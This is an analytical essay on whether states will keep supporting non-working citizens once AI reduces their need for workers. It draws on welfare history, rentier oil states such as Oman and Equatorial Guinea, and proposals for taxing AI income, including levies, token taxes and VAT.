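The first claim is easier to believe for schools than for pensions. Suppose a government spends €10,000 on treating and retraining a worker, who then earns an extra €20,000 over the rest of her career. If the government collects 40% of that, it gets €8,000 back, so the net cost is €2,000. If AI leaves her with no job to return to, the net cost is the full €10,000, and the financial case for helping her is much weaker.

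But governments spend more on pensions than on any other social programme, even though paying €10,000 to a retired widow never brought in much revenue. A defender of the argument could reply that pensions are part of a bargain with workers, who pay contributions now because they expect a pension later. On that version of the argument, people who have already worked would keep their claim, and people who never get to work would be at risk of losing support.

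### What the world wars did

The argument's best historical support comes from war. In the late nineteenth century, military concern about the health of young men was one reason governments introduced health insurance. Around 1900, British politicians worried about the birth rate and infant deaths, and they improved children's health partly to maintain the empire. Both examples come from *Guns and Butter?* (Obinger and Schmitt, 2011), which is mainly about the Cold War.

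The world wars did much more to expand state support. Obinger, Schmitt and Seelkopf (2022), in *Mass Warfare and the Development of the Modern Welfare State*, looked at when 15 Western countries introduced or reformed unemployment compensation and family allowances. Many reforms to unemployment compensation came just after the First World War, and many family allowances came just after the Second. How badly a country suffered mattered more than whether it had been at war.

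An earlier study by Obinger and Schmitt compared social spending in 18 Western countries after the Second World War. They combined three indicators into an index of war intensity, meant to capture differences in countries' experiences of combat and occupation. For each year from 1950 to 1980, they estimated how social spending as a share of GDP varied with the index, after accounting for wealth, age structure, trade, left-wing government and the age of the welfare state. Countries hit harder by the war spent more until the late 1960s, and by 1980 the difference had practically disappeared. The yearly estimates are rough because each uses six explanatory variables and only 18 countries, but the study's regressions on all the years together largely agree with them.

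Some of the mechanisms fit premise 4 well. Because governments had asked millions of mostly young and poor men to risk their lives, the public demanded that the rich contribute too. This "conscription of wealth" helped to introduce progressive taxes and raise existing ones. In Japan and Korea, the top rate of inheritance tax reached 90% just after the Second World War. If drones replaced these soldiers, nobody would have this kind of claim on the rich.

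Most of the other ways war raised social spending have little to do with whether the state needed anyone. War left disabled people, widows, refugees and unemployed munitions workers. It also exposed people of all classes to similar dangers, which made social insurance more popular. Spending rose most where the fighting was at home and many civilians died. The United States raised a huge army but was barely attacked, and it developed generous programmes for veterans and a small welfare state for everyone else. If the need for soldiers had been the main cause, the American welfare state should have grown much more.

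Veterans also fit premise 4 poorly, because governments kept paying them long after they had stopped being useful. A disabled veteran of 65 kept his pension even though he could neither fight nor do much work. In 1950, war victims received over 30% of social spending in some countries, and thirty-five years after the war they still received almost 10% in a few. Obinger and Schmitt attribute the decline to recipients dying and war orphans growing up.

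### The Cold War as a welfare race

During the Cold War, governments in Western Europe had reason to worry that workers would find communism attractive, especially since communist states promised everyone a job. Eastern governments had to explain why their people were poorer. About 3.6 million people left East Germany before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. Historians such as Eric Hobsbawm have argued that this rivalry made both sides more generous.

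*Guns and Butter?* was the first statistical test of the idea. It covers 16 countries in Western Europe and five in the Eastern bloc from 1961 to 1989. Its model is

Δ*Y* = ρ*Wy* + *X*β + ε

Here Δ*Y* is the yearly change in a country's social spending, in percentage points of GDP. *Wy* is the average change in the rival bloc, and *X* contains other influences such as economic growth and the share of old people. The key number is ρ, which measures how much a country's spending responds to the rival bloc's. If ρ is 0.28, a country raises its spending by 0.28 points when the rival bloc raises its own by one point.

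These are the estimates when the model gives every country in the rival bloc equal weight and allows a year for governments to respond.

| Countries | Period | Estimated response (ρ) | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both blocs | 1961–89 | 0.28 | Yes |
| Both blocs | 1960s | −0.15 | No |
| Both blocs | 1970s | 0.48 | Yes |
| Both blocs | 1980s | 0.22 | No |
| West only | 1961–89 | 0.06 | No |
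| West only | 1970s | 0.76 | Yes |

The evidence for a welfare race comes mainly from the 1970s, and for the West entirely from that decade. The model weights five Eastern countries equally, so every Western country faces the same number in a given year, the average change in those five. The Western estimate for the 1970s therefore depends on about ten yearly values, from a decade when recessions pushed up social spending in many countries at once. Obinger and Schmitt controlled for growth and unemployment and checked that the oil crises did not explain the result, but ten values are too few to rule out every other shared cause. The Eastern figures are also shares of net material product, a communist measure of output that left out most services.

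Three other results don't fit the idea that governments acted out of fear of communism. The response was no stronger in countries close to the rival bloc, and it was weaker when large economies had more influence in the model. It also didn't depend on how many votes a Western country's Communist party won, although fear of communism should have made governments most generous where many of their own voters were communists.

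The history of the Eastern bloc is more convincing. Its governments could not claim to have won a free election, and they had seen uprisings in 1953, 1956 and 1968. In 1971, after months of unrest in Poland, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev told the Polish leadership to win support by modernising its social policy. East Germany adopted a similar course under Erich Honecker. These governments needed workers, but revolt was the immediate danger.

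### When the need disappears

Pessimists can use the same evidence to argue the opposite. If rivalry made governments generous because armies and factories needed people, it should make them less generous once armies and factories need machines instead. But this follows only if being needed was the main reason for the support, and support that began for that reason may still continue after the need ends.

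The end of conscription in Britain and the United States partly tests whether states support people because they need them. Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960, and the United States stopped drafting men in 1973. Both governments spend a larger share of GDP on social programmes today than they did then, even though they no longer need a mass army. But they still needed workers and taxpayers, so these cases cover only soldiers, one of the groups that AI might replace.

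Social spending in Western Europe also did not collapse when the Soviet bloc did in 1989. Many governments did cut what each unemployed person received, but Cold War rivalry did not protect unemployed people in Britain. By 1985, Britain had already made its deep cut to the replacement rate, the share of previous earnings that unemployment benefits replace.

Governments also still need soldiers. Latvia brought back conscription in 2024, and Denmark extended it to women in 2025. For the next few years at least, the war in Ukraine gives European governments a traditional reason to care about the health and loyalty of young people, but less reason to care about people too old or too ill to serve.

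### Four places that live on oil

No country has yet replaced its workers with AI, but several governments don't need to tax their workers. These rentier states get most of their income from sources such as oil. Kulveit and colleagues use them as an example of governments becoming less responsive to their citizens, and Drago and Laine base much of their argument on them.

Some researchers expect the rulers of rentier states to buy loyalty with generous benefits. Others expect them to keep the money, since they don't need a productive population. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog point out in *From Rents to Welfare* (2023) that both have happened. The table compares four places with a lot of oil revenue. Norway and Alaska also have large incomes from other sources, so they are only partly rentier states.

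| Place | Support for citizens | Treatment of non-citizens | Political rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | A full welfare state, which mostly predates oil | Legal residents join the national insurance scheme, and full basic pensions require long residence | Free elections; foreigners can vote locally after three years |
| Alaska | A yearly cash dividend, including for children, besides ordinary US programmes | Permanent residents and refugees get the dividend; temporary visitors do not | Free elections |
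| Oman | Free health care and schools; monthly payments for old people, children and disabled people | Foreign workers, about two in five residents, cannot claim most of the cash payments | A sultan rules; an elected council has limited powers |
| Equatorial Guinea | Very little outside the president's circle | Few protections, and repeated deportations of African migrants | The same president since a coup in 1979 |

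Oman and Equatorial Guinea are the most useful pair to compare. Both had natural resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person a year from 1995 to 2014, and each had a single ruler from the 1970s until at least 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per 1,000 live births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Human Rights Watch reported in *Manna From Heaven?* (2017) that Equatorial Guinea had spent only 2–3% of its budget on health and education in 2008 and 2011, and about 80% on large infrastructure projects.

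Neither government needed its people's taxes, so a need for tax revenue can't explain the difference. Eibl and Hertog argue that Oman's rulers provided welfare because they were afraid of being overthrown. In the 1960s and early 1970s, a left-wing rebellion in the province of Dhofar threatened the monarchy, just as oil money began to arrive. Sultan Qaboos, who deposed his father in 1970, fought the rebels and also built clinics, schools and roads. Eibl and Hertog then tested their explanation on countries around the world. They found that threats to take over the central government led to better welfare in oil-rich states, but not in states without oil.

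Fear of unrest again led governments to promise more support in 2011, when protests spread through the Arab world. Within days of demonstrations in the port of Sohar, Oman's government promised 50,000 jobs and a monthly payment of 150 rials (about $390) to registered job-seekers. Saudi Arabia announced spending of about $130 billion that year.

Oman has since created formal entitlements. Under a 2023 law, citizens aged 60 or over receive 115 rials (about $300) a month, and there are also payments for children and disabled people. Recipients do not need to have worked. Premise 4 gives no reason to expect this from an unelected government funded largely by oil and gas.

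### The workers the Gulf needs

The treatment of foreign workers in the Gulf is even harder to reconcile with premise 4. They do most of the private-sector work in Oman and Saudi Arabia, so the economy depends heavily on them, yet they get far less from the state than citizens, who are less useful as workers. Citizens get more because they belong to the country and are harder to remove, whereas a government can send foreign workers home when they lose their jobs or grow old.

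A pessimist can fairly reply that employers do not need any particular foreign worker, since they can replace him with another from abroad. Rudra gives a similar explanation for why workers in poor countries could not win better benefits. But this means that people are protected by being able to make a government suffer consequences for ignoring them, not by being useful. Many useful workers have never been able to do this.

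If the Gulf states are a guide, a country that lives on income from AI may treat its own citizens well but exclude everyone else. Migrants, people without papers and citizens of countries with no AI industry would have no claim to the money, however much they had lost.

### Are most Saudis and Omanis destitute?

Some AI papers exaggerate the resource curse. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing the use of AI, describes Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as states that depend on oil and claims that most of their citizens live in "abject poverty". It uses this claim to argue that governments will lose their reason to look after people once AI companies pay most of the taxes.

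The claim is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Life expectancy in both is close to 80 years, and by 2010 Oman's child death rate was less than a third of the Middle Eastern average. Saudi Arabia does not regularly publish a poverty rate, so outsiders have to estimate it. The UN's economic commission for the region has estimated that about one in seven Saudi nationals and one in ten Omani nationals are poor, using poverty lines set well above abject poverty. Those figures leave out foreign workers, some of whom live in very bad conditions.

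Venezuela is closer to the description. A survey by Venezuelan universities found more than three-quarters of the population in extreme poverty in 2021. But the government had spent heavily on the poor while oil prices were high, and the poverty followed years of mismanagement and a collapse in oil production. Venezuela shows the risk of funding benefits from a single source of income that can disappear. It doesn't show that governments stop supporting people when they have plenty of oil money.

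Drago and Laine acknowledge that some rentier states have large safety nets, and they discuss Eibl and Hertog's work on Oman. But they object that a ruler who gives in to a threat can return to repression later, and that AI will make revolts much easier to prevent. They rely here on *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025), which describes the danger of a "despotic Leviathan", a state whose surveillance and control leave people little freedom. The objection is serious because fear of revolt made Gulf rulers share oil money with ordinary citizens. If AI removes that fear, an autocracy that lives on AI revenue might share little of it with ordinary citizens, more like Equatorial Guinea than Oman.

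Bullock and colleagues also describe the opposite danger, an "absent Leviathan", in which companies and other groups with powerful AI become stronger than the state. People who do not work could lose support in that case too, because a government that can't tax AI companies has little money to distribute.

### Does oil prevent democracy?

Whether a windfall weakens democracy matters here because voters are the main alternative to revolt. Political scientists have argued about it for 25 years.

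Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic. Ross suggested that governments with oil money can keep taxes low and hand out benefits, so people demand less of a say, and that these governments can also afford more police and soldiers. He also argued that oil can make a country rich without the changes in education and work that often lead to democracy.

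Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* They argued that Ross and others had mostly compared different countries, which may differ for reasons much older than oil. Saudi Arabia, for example, was a monarchy before it exported oil. Haber and Menaldo instead followed each country as its dependence on resources rose and fell, in some cases using data from as early as 1800. They also compared resource-rich countries with others in the same region to estimate what would have happened without the resources. They found no general tendency for resources to make countries less democratic, and in many of their tests resources seemed to make them more democratic.

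Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that analysing the whole period together hid an important change. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from poorer countries' oil. Governments then nationalised the industry, and the money began to go directly to rulers. Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data, allowing oil's effect to change around 1980, and found that oil did appear to hinder democracy in the later period.

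Their reply seems right that who receives the money is crucial, but this also complicates the comparison with AI. Most AI profits currently go to private companies, as oil profits did before nationalisation, and governments receive only what they can tax. A government that owned the AI industry would be much closer to the rentier states that worry Ross.

The dispute is about countries that become more or less democratic, and most of the damage attributed to oil is that autocracies stay autocratic. Established democracies have done better. Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti (2019) found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

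### Institutions that came before the money

Norway is the usual example of a country that handled oil well. It already had a competent civil service, independent courts, decades of democracy and a national insurance scheme, dating from 1967, when it found its first large field in 1969. The oil fund it set up later holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each resident, and the government normally plans to spend only the fund's expected return. Norway also kept taxing wages and consumption heavily, so the state continued to depend on its people for revenue.

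Alaska shows that a democracy can also promise payments and then reduce them. The state began saving part of its oil income in 1976 and abolished its income tax in 1980. Its first dividend law would have paid people more for each year they had lived in Alaska, but the US Supreme Court struck the law down in 1982 for treating newcomers unfairly. That year, the state paid $1,000 to everyone who qualified.

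For decades, politicians treated the formula for Alaska's dividend as nearly untouchable. Then oil prices fell, and in 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for that year's payment. The state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the legislature had to approve the dividend each year like any other spending. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as the first one, but worth about 30% as much after inflation. Alaskans still had their votes, but with no state income tax to fill the gap, they had to choose between the dividend and public services.

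Many of the countries likely to earn the most from AI resemble Norway more than Equatorial Guinea, because they have working elections and old welfare states. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that people still ran Norway's courts, civil service and police after it found oil, whereas AI could replace the staff of such institutions. Norway's institutions protected its people from the effects of oil partly because oil could not do the institutions' work. This is the best reason to doubt that countries with AI wealth will repeat Norway's success, though it applies only if governments give AI much more than office tasks.

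### Votes without work

Democracies already support millions of people who will never work again or never could. Pensioners are powerful voters, but governments also support people with severe disabilities, who are few and often poor. The need for tax revenue or soldiers, or the fear of revolt, does not easily explain this support. Voters may feel an obligation to disabled people, or may know that anyone can become disabled.

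The right to vote also no longer depends on having a job, as it once partly did. Until 1918, British men who received poor relief could not vote. The law that ended this also gave the vote to nearly all other men and to most women over 30, during a war for which Britain had needed both men and women. Pessimists can fairly count this as evidence that states give rights to people they need. But no government took those rights back when the need passed. Unemployed people kept the vote even in the early 1930s, when more than a fifth of insured British workers were out of work.

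Unemployed people's votes did not fully protect their benefits. A crisis could still hurt unemployed people badly, although the state did not abandon them. In 1931, the British government cut unemployment benefits by 10% and imposed a strict means test on the long-term unemployed. It reversed the cut in 1934, when its finances had improved.

Replies to the two AI works mostly accept that people could lose their bargaining power but differ over how it would happen. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger on AI, treats a gradual loss of control as the default outcome, even if developers work out how to make AI do what its users want. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* agrees in particular that societies have had to keep people productive to survive, and that AI would remove this need.

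A critic in the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* doubted that people would lose control if societies withheld strong property rights from AI systems until they knew the systems' values were safe. In that case, humans would still own the companies and the profits. A co-author of the paper replied that serious disempowerment was possible even then, and that he expected this safeguard to fail first. For someone with no savings, human ownership helps only if the owners pay taxes and the government passes the money on.

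*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* suggests giving power to citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen by lot, without regard to their jobs or wealth. But an assembly, like a parliament, needs officials, police and tax collectors to carry out its decisions.

### What generosity costs in a race

Even a government that wants to support its people might be unable to afford it if rivals spend their money on AI and weapons instead. How serious this is depends on whether the disadvantage compounds over time. If a country spends 20% of its GDP on people who do not work and a rival spends nothing, the first country needs an economy 25% larger to have the same amount left over. Many countries' economies differ in size by far more than that.

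The gap could grow if AI lets countries get more growth from the output they invest. If an economy grows by 0.2% a year for each 1% of GDP it invests, a country that invests 50% grows by 10% a year. One that invests 30% and spends the other 20% on support grows by 6%. After 20 years, the first economy is 6.7 times its original size and the second 3.2 times. A rival twice as rich could be a real military threat, and the argument of MacInnes and his co-authors is most worrying in that situation.

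But the generous country can eventually spend less than 20% of GDP without cutting benefits. Once its economy is 3.2 times as large, the same benefits for the same number of people cost only about 6% of GDP, or about 13% if the number of recipients doubles. A government could therefore protect the real value of benefits and invest more every year, as long as it could tax the growth. Non-workers would fall behind the owners of AI, but the government would not have to make them poorer to keep up with its rivals.

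## Whether income from AI can be taxed where people lose work

Premise 5 of the pessimistic argument is that AI puts governments under more pressure than trade did. When rich countries opened to trade, they cut taxes on capital and replaced the revenue with taxes on work and consumption. They could do this because most adults still earned wages. AI could shrink those wages and turn part of them into profits for a foreign company.

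### Less income from work

Suppose a country produces 100 units of output a year. Workers earn 60 and pay 30% of it in tax, while owners of capital earn 40 and pay 15%. The government collects 18 from work and 6 from capital, or 24 in total. AI then shifts 20 units of income from workers to owners. In the worst case, a third of the owners' income also goes to foreign companies that the government cannot tax.

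| Situation | Labour income | Taxable capital income | Revenue | Capital tax rate needed to raise 24 | Output needed to raise 24 at the old rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60 | 40 | 24 | 15% | 100 |
| AI shifts income to domestic owners | 40 | 60 | 21 | 20% | 114 |
| A third of capital income is out of reach | 40 | 40 | 18 | 30% | 133 |

The problem is manageable if all the owners live in the country. A capital tax of 20%, still well below the rate on work, would be enough, and so would 14% more output. If the government cannot tax a third of the income, it has to either double the tax on the remaining capital, including that of businesses that gain nothing from AI, or wait for output to grow by a third, which takes 29 years at 1% a year.

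Even then the government would only have as much money as before, and more people would need support. If it used to spend 10 on support and the number of recipients rises by half, it would need 15 for support and 29 in total, so output would have to reach 161.

In OECD countries between 1994 and 2007, greater openness to trade generally went with more tax revenue from employees and consumers. It is uncertain whether AI is already reducing workers' share of income. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites a study in which AI development lowered that share across European regions. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) describes the evidence as mixed on whether job losses are visible in whole economies yet.

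### Which parts of the AI business can move

A company can build a data centre almost anywhere with enough electricity, but it can't move the building afterwards. By Wossnig's figures, the building lasts 15 to 30 years, while the most advanced chips inside are obsolete in two or three, so the owner soon has to decide whether to install the next chips there or somewhere cheaper. A government that raises taxes on a finished data centre may collect more for a few years and then lose much of the computing.

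Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, warn that taxes on electricity or water could lead AI companies to look for the lowest taxes, including abroad. Virginia may provide an early test, because its lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. However, Leicht points out in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that the United States has a limited number of suitable sites and limited political tolerance for more data centres, so a country with spare electricity can bargain.

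The chip industry is harder to move. Kenneth Rogoff, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, notes that demand for memory chips has turned South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix into trillion-dollar companies. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced chips. In *Who are the likely winners and losers in the AI race?* (2026), Rogoff treats countries with such companies as likely winners, along with the United States and China.

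An AI model is a file and a set of legal rights. A company can transfer the rights to an affiliate in a low-tax country and book the profits there, as multinationals already do with other digital assets. OpenAI's British customers have contracts with its Irish affiliate or the American parent company, according to Wossnig, so the profit on those sales need not be booked in Britain.

Staff move more slowly than profits, but the best-paid ones do move, and they then pay income tax in their new country. Rogoff describes pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars for top programmers in the San Francisco area, and says that many of India's most talented people have left for California.

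Final customers are the least mobile part of the supply chain. A retailer in Lyon can switch to another AI supplier or have a foreign subsidiary buy the service, but its shoppers still live in Lyon. This is the main argument for a destination-based tax, which a government charges based on where the customer is, regardless of where the producer or its servers are.

How much this matters depends on who receives the income from AI, and economists disagree about that. Wossnig expects competition to keep returns on hardware low, since anyone can rent similar chips, and expects the lasting profit to go to the owners of the best models. Most of the tax base would then be legal rights to those models, which can be held in any country. Growiec and colleagues instead expect software to become abundant and the computers and robots it runs on to become the bottleneck, so that the owners of this hardware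 eventually receive nearly all income. The tax base would then be mostly physical, and governments would compete for it much as they have competed for factories.

### Taxing profits, servers or sales

Governments could tax AI at several points. The taxes differ most in what happens when a company rearranges its business. A computing tax applies to the calculations chips perform. A token tax applies to the units of text or data a model processes, or to their sale. Under a withholding tax, the customer deducts tax from payments it sends abroad.

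| Tax | If the servers move abroad | If the AI company books its income abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate tax on profits | Loses the profit from running the servers | Loses most of the revenue |
| Tax on computing or data-centre electricity | Loses the revenue | No change |
| Token tax on AI companies based in the country | No change if the company itself stays | Loses revenue, and customers can switch to foreign suppliers |
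| Levy or token tax on sales to local customers | No change | Some loss if the company can disguise where it made the sale |
| Withholding tax on licence fees | No change | Some loss if the fees go through a country with a favourable tax treaty |
| VAT on what consumers buy | No change | Little change |

Tokens are awkward to tax. Wossnig summarises the objections of Dave Friedman, who points out that AI companies write the software that divides text into tokens and could redesign it to produce fewer. The price of a token has also been falling by a factor of roughly 200 a year. A fixed charge of $1 per million tokens is a 10% tax when a million tokens cost $10, but it is 20 times the price if they cost 5 cents a year later.

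*Position* avoids this problem by proposing a percentage of the customer's bill, which makes the token tax much like a sales tax. Cloud companies would check the bills on the government's behalf. That might work in the United States, but a small country has little power to make an American cloud company audit an American AI company. A business can also download a free model and run it on its own computers, so there is no sale to tax.

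A bigger difficulty is that the government may collect less tax than before. Suppose a clothing retailer spends €10 million a year on customer-service staff. Across the OECD, taxes take about a third of what it costs to employ someone, which is about €3.3 million here. The retailer replaces the staff with a foreign AI service for €6 million, so its profit rises by €4 million. At a corporate tax rate of 25%, it pays €1 million more in tax. The government is about €2.3 million a year worse off until the former staff find other work, and it may have to pay them benefits as well.

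A 10% tax on the AI bill would recover €0.6 million if the AI company bore the cost. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a levy of 3% of revenue, which would recover €0.18 million. Recovering the whole €2.3 million would require a rate of 39%, or 52% if the AI company passed the tax on to the retailer, because the retailer would then have less profit to tax. At 52%, the AI service would cost the retailer €9.1 million, and the retailer would still save money by dismissing its staff.

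*Position* would exempt this sale. It proposes taxing AI that people buy for themselves but not AI that businesses use in production, because a tax on business inputs distorts investment. VAT also spares business purchases, but it taxes the final product, such as a shirt, when a consumer buys it. A token tax applies only to tokens, so it would not tax a shirt made with the help of AI. The proposed tax would therefore fall on someone who chats with AI at home but miss most of the AI that replaces staff.

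VAT is more robust because a shirt carries the same tax whether a person or an AI system answers customers' questions, and wherever the servers are. Revenue falls only if people spend less, as those who lose their jobs probably will. The drawback, as with any consumption tax, is that pensioners and people on benefits pay it too.

### A simulated country that imports its AI

Wossnig compared several of these taxes in a simulated economy of 2,000 households, representing a country such as Britain that buys its AI from a foreign company. Robots gradually replace routine workers, and AI later replaces more skilled ones. The foreign company charges a markup equal to a quarter of the value that the skilled part of the economy produces, or about 13% of national output. Customers pay this markup as a licence fee and deduct it from their profits, so corporate tax does not apply to it.

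These are the long-run results.

| Policy | Revenue from taxes on capital and AI, % of output | Share of the country's capital in foreign hands |
|---|---|---|
| No special tax | 0.0 | 69% |
| No special tax, 80% of computing abroad | 0.0 | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI value used in the country | 3.7 | 51% |
| 30% withholding tax on licence fees, which the state pays out to residents | 4.0 | 40% |

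Wossnig then kept the 10% levy and moved 80% of the computing abroad. The levy still raised about 3.7% of output, whereas a tax on the servers would have lost 80% of its base. Wossnig acknowledges that this is nearly true by definition, because the levy applies to value used in the country, wherever the servers are.

Moving the servers did not reduce the government's revenue, but when the owner could book part of the markup in a low-tax country, revenue from the strongest combination of taxes fell by almost a third, from 7.6% to 5.3% of output. A levy on local use would therefore need strict rules about where companies report their sales.

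The owner could also supply less AI. When Wossnig allowed for this, output fell to about 78% of its untaxed level, but revenue from the AI taxes still rose with the tax rate. Wossnig concludes that the levy is costly but not self-defeating. This overlooks the revenue lost from other taxes. If untaxed output is 100, AI taxes that raise 7.6% of the remaining 78 bring in 5.9. A government that collects 30% of output from other taxes would lose 6.6 from them, so its total revenue would be lower than if it had not taxed AI. Wossnig describes the size of the output loss as illustrative, and a somewhat smaller loss would reverse this result.

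The 13% markup is an assumption too. OpenAI was reportedly spending well over a dollar for every dollar of revenue, so the large profits in the simulation have not arrived yet and may never do so. If the owner's pricing power grew as AI took over more work, the markup could reach a quarter of output. The 30% withholding rate is above what tax treaties usually allow. Foreign ownership is high in the simulation because the owner can spend its income only on the country's assets. When Wossnig let the owner spend everything on goods instead, foreign ownership fell to zero.

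### The budget of a country that owns AI companies

The United States has an easier task because many owners of the leading AI companies live and pay tax there. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated how AI might affect the federal budget over 30 years if Congress changed nothing. They started from the Congressional Budget Office's projection, in which federal debt rises from 101% to 175% of GDP, and added four illustrative scenarios without giving probabilities.

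| Scenario | Extra productivity growth, points a year | Fewer workers | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years, compared with the projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 39 points of GDP lower |
| The rich gain | 0.5 | None | The richest fifth | 49 points lower |
| People lose jobs while new jobs emerge | 0.5 | 2% | The richest fifth | 49 points lower |
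| Many jobs disappear for good | 1.0 | 6% | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 49 points lower |

In the scenario where many jobs disappear for good, productivity growth rises twice as much as in the one where only the rich gain, but debt improves by the same amount. This is because all the extra income goes to capital, which Dynan and colleagues expect to be taxed at about 15%, compared with an average of 25.9% for the richest fifth. They estimated that ordinary returns on new investment are taxed at about 10%, and unusually high profits and returns on existing assets at 28%. The average is 19%, which they lowered to 15% to allow for evasion. If the extra income were taxed at 25.9%, debt would be 94 points lower.

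Even so, the federal budget improves in all four scenarios. In the simple example, revenue fell from 24 to 21 because income moved to capital and output did not grow. For the case where many jobs disappear for good, Dynan and colleagues assume that GDP will be 35% higher after 30 years, which would raise the example's revenue from 21 to about 28.

For people who do not work, the source of the improvement matters more than its size. In the scenario where everyone gains, 30 of the 39 points come from government spending growing more slowly than the economy. Social Security raises retirees' pensions in line with prices, so they keep their purchasing power but fall behind wages when productivity grows faster. The budget improves partly because pensioners do not share in the growth. Dynan and colleagues suspect some of the improvement is illusory, because American governments have usually kept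 most other spending roughly stable relative to GDP.

The estimates also leave out most of the cost of helping people who lose work. If 2% of the US labour force were displaced at any one time, that would be about 3 million people, and 6% would be about 10 million. Competition from Chinese imports eliminated between 1.5 and 2 million US manufacturing jobs from 2000 to 2007. On these assumptions, AI would hurt more workers than Chinese imports did, but it would also enlarge the economy, so there would be more income to support them.

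The money would cover little of the cost if Congress decided to support everyone. Dynan and colleagues calculate that a universal payment of $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, almost as much as all current federal spending apart from defence and interest. They add that a higher tax on capital would raise less money, and slow growth more, if other governments did not raise theirs too.

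### Countries that buy their AI from abroad

In *AI, Jobs, and the Rest of the World*, Leicht argues that only the United States will keep a lasting tax base. Income would move abroad to American AI developers, cloud companies and chip designers. Within each country, it would also move from wages to corporate profits, which governments tax less. So a country's economy could grow while its tax revenue fell. Leicht also expects American workers to adapt faster, because more of them will already be using AI when systems that can replace them arrive.

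Rogoff similarly concludes that countries outside the AI supply chain would have no windfall profits to redistribute and no surge in tax revenue to pay for a basic income. In Africa, hundreds of millions of people still lack electricity. Chile, Peru and Mexico could earn a lot from copper and other minerals that the AI industry needs, though Rogoff warns of the resource curse.

A weakness of destination-based taxes is that they raise money where people use AI, which is not always where people lose work. Indian outsourcing companies, for example, employ people to do office work for customers in other countries. If an American bank replaces an Indian contractor with an American AI service, the job disappears in India, but the customer, the AI company and probably the servers are all in the United States. India would collect nothing from that service through a tax on local sales.

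For work that serves the home market, the pessimistic case depends on whether people find other jobs. In the retailer example, €6 million goes abroad and €4 million stays in the country as profit or lower prices. If the former staff never work again, the country loses €10 million in wages and gains €4 million, so it is €6 million poorer. If they earn more than €6 million in new jobs, the country is richer. If competition pushes the price of the AI service down to €1 million, they need to earn only €1 million between them for the country to break even.

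Cheap AI would therefore help countries that import it. Much depends on how closely free models can match the best ones. In Wossnig's simulation, competition from free models could eliminate the foreign owner's markup. Wossnig says this would leave the treasury nothing to tax, but the claim is about taxes on capital and AI. The money saved would go to local workers and owners, who pay ordinary taxes on what they earn and spend.

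By early 2026, Chinese models that anyone could download led the popularity charts, according to Wossnig. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, however, Leicht sees signs that Chinese companies are giving up on free release, and doubts that cheaper rivals can afford enough computing to keep up. In *AI, Jobs, and the Rest of the World*, Leicht expects AI agents, which carry out whole tasks, to differ from each other more than chatbots do. Their makers could then charge high prices more easily.

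Importers also need permission to buy AI. Leicht reports that no foreign company or government was on the initial access list for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in April 2026, and that US export controls later effectively cut off global access to another model, Claude Fable 5. Some countries could secure access by hosting American data centres. Even those on what Leicht calls the "permanent periphery" would grow and become healthier, but they would fall further behind the leaders and have little influence over them. This serious loss of power would not by itself force a government to cut pensions.

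A government without an AI industry can also buy shares in foreign AI companies, as Norway's oil fund can. Dynan and colleagues discuss public ownership only for the United States, but one of their arguments applies anywhere. Companies avoid tax to leave more for their shareholders, so a government that owns shares benefits from the profits wherever the company books them. But the government first needs money to buy the shares, and if it buys after prices have risen, it may earn only ordinary returns.

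### Digital services taxes and American threats

Several governments already tax digital businesses where their customers are. A digital services tax applies to the revenue that large technology companies earn from users in a country, even if they report no profit there. Britain has charged 2% since 2020. More than a dozen countries have such taxes, which mostly affect American companies, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026).

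On 26 June 2026, President Donald Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all US imports from any country that imposes a digital services tax on American companies. He said the tariff would override any trade deal and take effect immediately if a country went ahead with the tax. EU countries had met his deadline for cutting tariffs on American goods the day before, as Chiacu and Lawder (2026) reported in *Trump threatens 100% tariff on any country that imposes digital services tax*. The EU said it would not back down, according to The Next Web's *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes* (2026).

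Trump has less legal power to carry out the threat than his wording suggests. In February 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs he had imposed under emergency powers. He replaced them with a 10% worldwide tariff that could last only 150 days. When it expired in July, his administration turned to Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs against countries whose trade practices the US government finds unreasonable or discriminatory.

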